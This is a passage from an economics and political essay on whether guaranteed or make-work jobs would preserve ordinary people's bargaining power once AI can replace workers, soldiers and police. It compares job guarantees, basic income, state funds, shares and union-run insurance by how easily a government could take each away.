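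Economic growth makes this argument stronger, because supporting everyone would take a smaller share of output. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of American GDP. If output grew tenfold, giving everyone the same consumption as today would take 7 percent of it, a smaller share than any of these countries already spends on social programs. Taxpayers could therefore support everybody even if they became considerably less generous than they are now.

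The historical trend is weaker evidence than the arithmetic, because social spending rose while workers could strike and more people were gaining the vote, and the power of workers and voters may have caused the rise. Pensioners also vote, and most taxpayers expect to become pensioners. But Leicht concedes that redistribution kept growing after armies became smaller and more technical, which the thin veneer view does not predict.

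Leicht doubts that low cost protects a program. The United States cut its foreign aid through USAID even though the sums were small and the reported benefits large. The recipients were foreigners who could not vote in American elections, so the cuts show what can happen to people without leverage but don't establish how citizens would be treated. Today's living standards may also become more expensive to provide, since land and housing prices could rise as everything else gets cheaper.

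Barnett and colleagues use Qatar to illustrate what the future could look like. Migrants make up about 94 percent of its workforce, and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. AI systems would take the place of the migrants, and humanity would be the small, comfortable group of citizens. But Qataris receive this money from a ruling family that controls the gas, and Barnett and colleagues do not explain in this comparison who would control the AI.

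Even a job that gives people no leverage may be worth more to them than its pay. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), which was supported by Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would stay even if offered 120 percent of their salary. Some people could therefore be better off being given a job than being given cash. They would also have less bargaining power, because someone who would turn down a larger income to keep a job would probably also accept a pay cut to keep it.

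### Automated police and soldiers

People whose work nobody needs can still riot or block roads, as unemployed Argentines did. Rulers have always needed other people to stop such unrest, and those people can refuse. In 1962 the Soviet general Matvei Shaposhnikov refused to use his tanks against marchers in Novocherkassk. Other troops opened fire on the marchers, but a ruler who expects many such refusals has to be careful about using force.

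Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI could remove this limit on autocrats. Swarms of armed drones could follow individual citizens, and AI systems could read everyone's messages to find dissent before it spread. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* similarly argues that AI systems loyal to one person could replace the soldiers and civil servants on whom even dictators now depend. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that democracies are also at risk, because nobody would be left in government to refuse or delay an unlawful order.

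Amodei also tells billionaires to support well-designed taxes now, because otherwise they will get bad ones "designed by a mob". This is good advice while mobs and voters are still powerful. If drones could disperse any crowd and elections no longer mattered, billionaires would have much less reason to take it.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of armed revolt was the main reason rulers accepted democracy, since countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. If so, losing the threat of revolt might matter less. But gun ownership is a poor measure of what rulers feared. Argentina's protesters brought down a president without an armed uprising, and British reformers in the 1830s openly argued that widening the vote would prevent revolution.

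Ordinary people might also get cheap drones, which would make repression harder. Von Knebel considers this possible but notes that terrorists and criminals would get them too.

### A wage that people cannot defend

The permit office from earlier shows how workers can keep a wage after losing the power to defend it. Each clerk earns 100 a day for work worth 150. If the clerks lost their jobs, the cheapest response to their anger would at first be to accept unrest costing 90 per clerk. Together they could therefore defend a wage of up to 240 (150 + 90).

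| Stage | Value of the clerk's work to the government | Cheapest way to deal with anger | Highest wage the clerks could defend | Actual wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 150 | 90 | 240 | 100 |
| AI can issue the permits for 20 | 20 | 90 | 110 | 100 |
| AI can also control crowds for 10 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| AI issues permits for 2, and government income grows tenfold | 2 | 10 | 12 | 100 |

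Once AI can issue the permits, a strike by all the clerks saves the government 80 per clerk each day instead of costing it 50, because software costing 20 replaces a wage of 100. The clerks can no longer gain leverage by refusing to work, but the government still prefers paying them to facing unrest. Once crowd control is cheap, the government no longer has that reason to pay them either.

In the last stage, the clerks still earn 100 a day. If the government's income per clerk was 1,000 a day at the start, it is now 10,000, and the wage has fallen from 10 percent of that income to 1 percent. The government may well keep paying out of habit or kindness, but the clerks could defend only 12 of the 100. If a new minister cut their pay to 50, a strike would save the government money and a riot would cost it 10.

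A richer economy has more to lose from a blocked road or a damaged power line, so the cost of unrest might rise well above 90. This would not help the clerks as long as the government could prevent the damage for 10. Anything that made suppression less attractive to the government would help them, such as voters who would throw it out for sending drones against a crowd.

### Where the historical cases stop being a guide

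All the payers in the historical cases still needed many people, even when they did not need the people in make-work jobs:

| Case | People the payer still needed | What AGI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf states | Migrants for most private work, and soldiers and police | Machines could do both kinds of work |
| Soviet factories | Spare workers for the rush at the end of the month | Workers could no longer gain from a labor shortage |
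| American railroads | Brakemen and conductors, who struck alongside the firemen | Surplus workers would have no needed colleagues to support them |
| Paris in 1848 | Soldiers, and militiamen recruited from the unemployed | The government could put down a revolt without recruiting anyone |
| Argentina's roadblocks | Police to clear the roads | A roadblock would still stop a driverless truck, but automated police might clear it sooner |

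People in the earlier cases could also look for work elsewhere. Soviet textile workers could hope for a job in another industry, and the Omani graduate who gave up on his government planned to work in a neighboring country. If AI could do nearly all useful work everywhere, people who left a make-work job would have to find another employer equally willing to pay for work it didn't need.

People in make-work jobs after AGI would have some advantages over those in past programs. Past programs often ended because the payer ran out of money, as the American carmakers did, which would be less likely in an economy growing rapidly through AI. Many governments that will receive AI income also already have an elected parliament to restrain them, which most Gulf rulers did not have when they began.

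### Voice that does not depend on work

The vote is the most important form of influence people could keep. Politicians competing for office would still have to offer the majority something, and in a rich economy they could afford to offer a lot. However, a vote matters only if the loser leaves office and officials carry out the winner's decisions. Until now, a president who ignored an election result has needed soldiers and civil servants to cooperate. If AI systems do their work, the outcome would depend on whether those systems obey the law or the president.

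Courts can protect people who have no leverage, as they protected New York's printers after strikes had stopped mattering. This protection could last for years, but legislatures can change the law, as India's did, and courts need somebody to enforce their rulings.

Owning part of the AI economy would give people an income that doesn't depend on a supervisor. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds that wages can rise while labor's share of income falls, but warns of danger to democracy if workers own little of the capital. It cites Norway's fund as an example of concentrated wealth that benefits people broadly. Shares are harder to take away than a ministry job because shareholders have a legal claim to them and no manager can dismiss a shareholder. But Leicht points out that a government could still confiscate shares from people who had no other power.

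All of these protections would be easier to establish while governments still need people. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* that governments should tax the use of AI before they lose their reasons to do so. Such a tax could fund redistribution, but it would not by itself give anyone a say in how to spend the money.

Some human jobs could also preserve influence because the people in them can refuse to act. Amodei worries about drone armies that only a few people control, and suggests that other branches of government might help oversee them. A law could require a human officer to approve each use of force, or a human judge to sign each prison sentence. These jobs could look like make-work, since an AI system might do the routine work just as well. But unlike a legally required second person in a crane cab, the officer or judge would be there so that someone could refuse.

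Jobs for a few thousand such officers and judges would not provide work for everyone else. These officials would protect the public only if they were willing to disobey and the government could not easily replace them. A government that wanted to escape this check would have good reason to attack their tenure, as the Trump administration has done with career officials who can delay its policies.

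## Job guarantees proposed for the AI era and the power they would give

Some American politicians and economists want the government to offer paid work to everyone, or at least to people whom AI leaves without a job. For now, most people who want work have it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, or 6.9 million people, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. Another 5.5 million wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed, because they had not looked for one recently or were not available to take one.

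### The proposals in late 2026

On September 17, 2026, Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts reintroduced her 2021 resolution for a federal job guarantee. *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026), from her office, describes an "enforceable legal right" to a good job for every adult who wants one. The federal government would fund the program, and communities would help run it locally. Participants would have health care and union protections, and do work such as caring for children and old people or improving public transit. They would earn at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026).

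A full-time job at that rate pays $52,000 a year. Hiring all 6.9 million unemployed people would cost about $360 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of GDP, before benefits, materials and supervisors. The cost could be much higher, because the median American wage was about $24 an hour in 2024. Tens of millions of people could earn more by leaving their private jobs, unless their employers raised their pay.

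For now, a job guarantee would give the most power to workers who earn less than it pays. A cleaner who earns $17 an hour could credibly threaten to quit if a public job at $25 were always available. Older relief programs usually paid too little to give anyone this leverage. But the threat works only on an employer who needs a person to do the cleaning. If a robot could do it for less, the cleaner would have to take the public job and depend on the government.

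The guarantee is unlikely to become law soon. Pressley's resolution calls for a program but would not create or fund it, and she would have to reintroduce the resolution when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then be in control, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), but an analyst it quotes expects them to propose job incentives and training, which are much more modest. Pressley may also have more urgent goals. Fox News' *‘Squad’ member announces ‘Majority Priorities’ including reparations, abolishing ICE after blue wave* (2026) names about a dozen of the 13 points in her agenda for the new majority, and the job guarantee is not among them.

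Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, wants full employment to be the main goal of AI policy. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) criticizes plans to give everyone an equal share of AI's gains as cash or stock. He argues that these plans undervalue the purpose and social contact people get from work and would use up money the government could spend on creating jobs. He also thinks workers need full employment to have power, since employers then have to compete for them.

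Sperling also argues that taxpayers will support a program for longer if they believe its recipients are contributing what they can. The Paris workshops fit this view, since rural voters turned against them partly because they thought they were paying for idleness. But Congress cut back the WPA and India's Parliament replaced its rural guarantee, even though workers in both programs built useful things. Taxpayers might also stop seeing a job as a contribution once they know a machine could do it for almost nothing.

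Sperling and Waldman (2026), in *The Solution to the AI Catch-22*, propose expanding national service for people in their twenties as a smaller first step. AmeriCorps and related programs now offer about 75,000 places a year in work such as tutoring and disaster relief, or about one for every 92 unemployed Americans. Sperling and Waldman want to add places now and prepare to add many more if young people's job prospects get worse.

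Supporters of a year of service worry that young people cannot get experience because AI does the work that beginners used to do. They cite research by Census Bureau economists, which found that after ChatGPT's release, graduates in the majors most exposed to AI became five percentage points less likely to find initial employment, and their early earnings fell by 13 percent. People who graduate in a recession can earn less for 10 to 15 years, so a year of service might prevent lasting harm. This assumes that an employer will want the experience afterwards. If AI can do experienced workers' jobs too, participants will have no job to move into when their service ends.

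China offers an example of protecting existing jobs instead of creating new ones. In December 2025, Beijing's labor authorities publicized the case of a company that had dismissed a map-data collector after automating the work with AI. Arbitrators found the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt AI, and so could not justify the dismissal as a response to unforeseeable change. Such rulings make it more expensive to replace current employees but don't help young people whom the company never hires.

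### Why advocates say this is not make-work

Markets provide too little of some kinds of work because the people who need it cannot pay. A frail man with a small pension may need help getting dressed every morning, but no company will send a carer for what he can afford. A government that cares about him may think the help is worth more than the carer's wage, and if so, the job is not make-work.

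*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a similar case for using the gains from AI to pay for "socially valuable jobs". It prefers them to a basic income, which it says could leave people with a "meaning vacuum". (It also reports that writers who favor an economy without growth propose a basic income even more often than a job guarantee.)

The advocates are right that much of this work needs doing, but a carer's job could become make-work in the same way as the tax inspector's. If the carer costs 120 a day and a robot can provide the same care for 10, employing the carer saves the government only the 10 it would have spent on the robot.

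Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that people want humans to do even when machines are cheaper and better at it, such as the work of priests and judges. Such jobs can survive only if customers can tell humans from machines, still prefer humans despite the machines' better results, and can afford them.

How much people prefer humans also determines how much leverage the workers have. If human company makes the carer's visit worth 60 more than the robot's, the carer's work is worth 70 to the government, still less than the wage of 120. During a strike, the robot would provide the care, and the client would lose only the human company. Carers' best hope might be that clients and their families would vote to keep human carers.

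The central uncertainty in Sperling's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* is whether AI will disrupt millions of jobs or push people out of the workforce altogether. Public jobs in care and teaching are a good response to disruption, but only while other people still need the workers' help.

### When unproductive work deserves a subsidy

Korinek and Juelfs ask how a government that wanted everyone to be as well off as possible would divide work and income as machines improved. In their model, this government would let the least productive people stop working first, because they give up as much free time as anyone else but produce less. Many welfare systems do the opposite and require poor people to work for their benefits.

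Some people would want to keep working because they enjoy it. Korinek and Juelfs argue that this alone does not justify a subsidy, because someone with enough income from another source can choose to work for little or no pay. A subsidy makes sense only if the work has benefits that the worker does not take into account. In simplified notation, the right subsidy is:

*s* = (*E* + *A* − *Â*) / *u*

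*E* is the benefit to other people of a little more work, *A* is its non-financial benefit to the worker, and *Â* is the non-financial benefit the worker expects. Dividing by *u*, the value of extra money to the worker, converts the result into money.

In an invented example with all values in money, a woman's job produces 2 a day and takes up free time that she values at 30. She would get 20 worth of satisfaction from the job but expects only 5, and her neighbors would gain 12. The total benefit is 34, which is more than 30, so she should take the job. But she expects a benefit of only 7, so she turns it down. A subsidy of 27, equal to her neighbors' gain of 12 plus the 15 in satisfaction she doesn't expect, would raise her expected benefit to 34, and she would take the job. If she already knew how satisfying the job was and nobody else gained from it, the right subsidy would be zero, and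 she would be better off at home.

The Rohingya experiment is a problem for the argument that work should be subsidized because it benefits the worker, since most of the refugees who had worked seem to have recognized that benefit. People who have never had such a job may still underestimate the benefit.

Korinek and Juelfs say that work may benefit people other than the worker, including through social connections and political stability. But work can also harm others, for example when commuters crowd the roads, and people disagree about which effects matter. There may also be better ways to get the benefits. Unemployment usually makes people unhappy, while retirement on average makes them happier, perhaps because society treats retirement as something they have earned. Korinek and Juelfs would support jobs for people who want them during the transition, but in the long run they prefer a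 basic income that doesn't require work.

Their model leaves out power because it assumes a government that wants everyone to do well. The gradual disempowerment argument is that governments may lose their reasons to want this. If having a job helped people hold the government to its promises, everyone would benefit, and that benefit could be counted in *E*. But a worker whom AI can replace for 2 a day adds very little to anyone's bargaining power, so power is a weak reason to subsidize ordinary jobs.

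### How easily a government could stop the payments

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks ways of sharing AI's gains by how much control people would have over the machines and companies that produce them. The table adds a guaranteed job to four of the paper's options.

| What people receive | What they control | How a government could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed job | Their own work | Dismiss individuals, underfund the program or repeal it |
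| A basic income | How they spend it | Cut the payment or let inflation erode it |
| Dividends from a state investment fund | The fund, through elected politicians | Keep the dividends or spend the fund |
| Shares of their own | Dividends, and votes if the shares carry them | Tax or confiscate the shares |
| Shares plus a "kill switch" | Machines that they can physically stop | Disable the switches or seize the machines |

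A job is easier to take away from one person than a universal basic income. A manager can dismiss an organizer for poor work and leave everyone else's wages alone, while a government that cut a universal basic income would anger everybody at once. The government could still attach conditions to payments, as Argentina did when it threatened to stop paying people who blocked roads.

Inflation can reduce the real value of a payment without a vote. To prevent this, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests linking a basic income to total output or capital. It also warns that, unless countries cooperate, owners might move their capital abroad to avoid the taxes that fund the income. A state fund has an advantage here because, as Trammell and Ho point out, a shareholder receives dividends wherever a company moves.

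But politicians can withhold a fund's dividends too. Alaska invests part of its oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Personal ownership is safer, but not completely. In 2010 Hungary's government got nearly all of the country's roughly three million private pension savers to hand their accounts to the state, largely by threatening their future state pensions.

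The kill switch would be the closest substitute for a strike, because enough owners acting together could stop production even if nobody needed their labor. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that letting people shut down or destroy critical equipment would be very dangerous. It would also work only while the government could not take control of the switches.

Cash may be more secure than this comparison suggests. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Bruenig (2026) argues that most Americans are without jobs at any time, including children, pensioners and full-time carers, and that ordinary welfare programs already solve the problem of supporting them. Cash can also give workers some of the power that Sperling wants from full employment. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, an unconditional income raises wages because people can afford to work less. Like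 the job guarantee, this income gives workers leverage only while employers need them.

A job guarantee would currently cost less than a universal basic income because most people would not use it. Korinek and Juelfs calculated in 2022 that paying every American $1,000 a month would take almost all of the federal government's revenue. The difference in cost would shrink as AI displaced more people. If half of the roughly 170 million people in the American labor force took guaranteed jobs at $52,000 a year, their wages would total about $4.4 trillion a year.

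### Ways to give participants more power

A job guarantee could include rights and institutions that make it harder to cut. Pressley's resolution has one, an enforceable right to a job. For that right to help someone with no savings, the program would have to pay the wage from the day officials failed to offer work, without waiting for a court to rule. India's guarantee promised a smaller allowance in that situation, but officials found ways to avoid paying it.

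A constitutional right to a job would be harder to repeal than India's law was. However, it could commit future taxpayers to an open-ended expense, and the government could meet its obligation by offering bad jobs far from workers' homes. The Soviet constitution guaranteed work, but workers still could not choose their government.

Participants would need an independent union to take cases to court, publicize abuses and organize protests. A strike would have little effect once AI could do the work. Organizing may also become harder when AI displaces workers, as The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* predicts. And a union could protect its members at the expense of newcomers. If the budget pays for 1,000 jobs and the union wins a 10 percent raise, the same budget will pay for only 909. A true guarantee prevents this by admitting everyone who applies, but then the government has to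 pay for the raise.

Unions could also gain power by running services for people without jobs. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting workers choose between a state unemployment fund and one run by a union or another worker organization. The fund they chose would receive their payroll contributions, pay their benefits if they lost their jobs, and help them retrain or find work. Employers would also contribute, and the federal government would add a subsidy. Running these funds would keep unions in touch with people who no longer had a workplace. In a poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the plan, at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments for and against.

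The government would still have a lot of control over these funds. It would decide which organizations to certify, so it could exclude a union that caused trouble. It could also make membership more expensive. Sweden's unions have long run unemployment funds, but after the government sharply raised the fees in 2007, union membership fell from 77 percent of employees in 2006 to 71 percent in 2008. AGI could cause a more basic problem, because payroll contributions would disappear if wages did. The funds would then depend on the federal subsidy, and unions might hesitate to criticize the government that paid it.

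Funding a program from outside the annual budget would protect it from the yearly vote that the WPA had to win. A tax on AI companies could go directly into a fund for guaranteed jobs, and a government that wanted to stop the payments would have to change the law. But this would also prevent voters from moving the money to something they needed more, such as hospitals. The people running the fund could become insiders themselves, with a secure income and little reason to listen to participants.

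Participants might also choose their own projects. A group that opened a good nursery would gain allies among the parents, who could campaign to save it. The risk is that those who run projects could use the places to demand political support. In Argentina's movements, some gave places only to people who joined their roadblocks. To reduce this risk, participants and local residents could choose the projects together while an independent office assigned the places. However, residents would have less reason to defend the human workers if AI could run the nursery equally well.

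The remaining option is to give more people jobs in which they can stop a decision, like the officer who would have to approve each use of force. Korinek lists overseeing AI among the work that humans might keep doing, and Brookings describes new state policies that require a human to take part in some automated decisions. But such a job is make-work if the person has ten seconds to approve each benefit denial and a manager who overrules every objection.

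Real authority has costs as well. Human reviewers can be slow, biased or corrupt, and Korinek and Juelfs suggest that AI judges might eventually make more accurate and humane decisions. Permanent reviewers could also become a small, privileged group that protected its own position. Juries avoid some of these problems because jurors serve briefly, courts choose them largely at random, and they have no career as jurors for the government to threaten. Many more people could take part if juries also reviewed evictions, benefit cuts or the use of police drones. But jurors would be paid for only a few days at a time, so they would still need another income.
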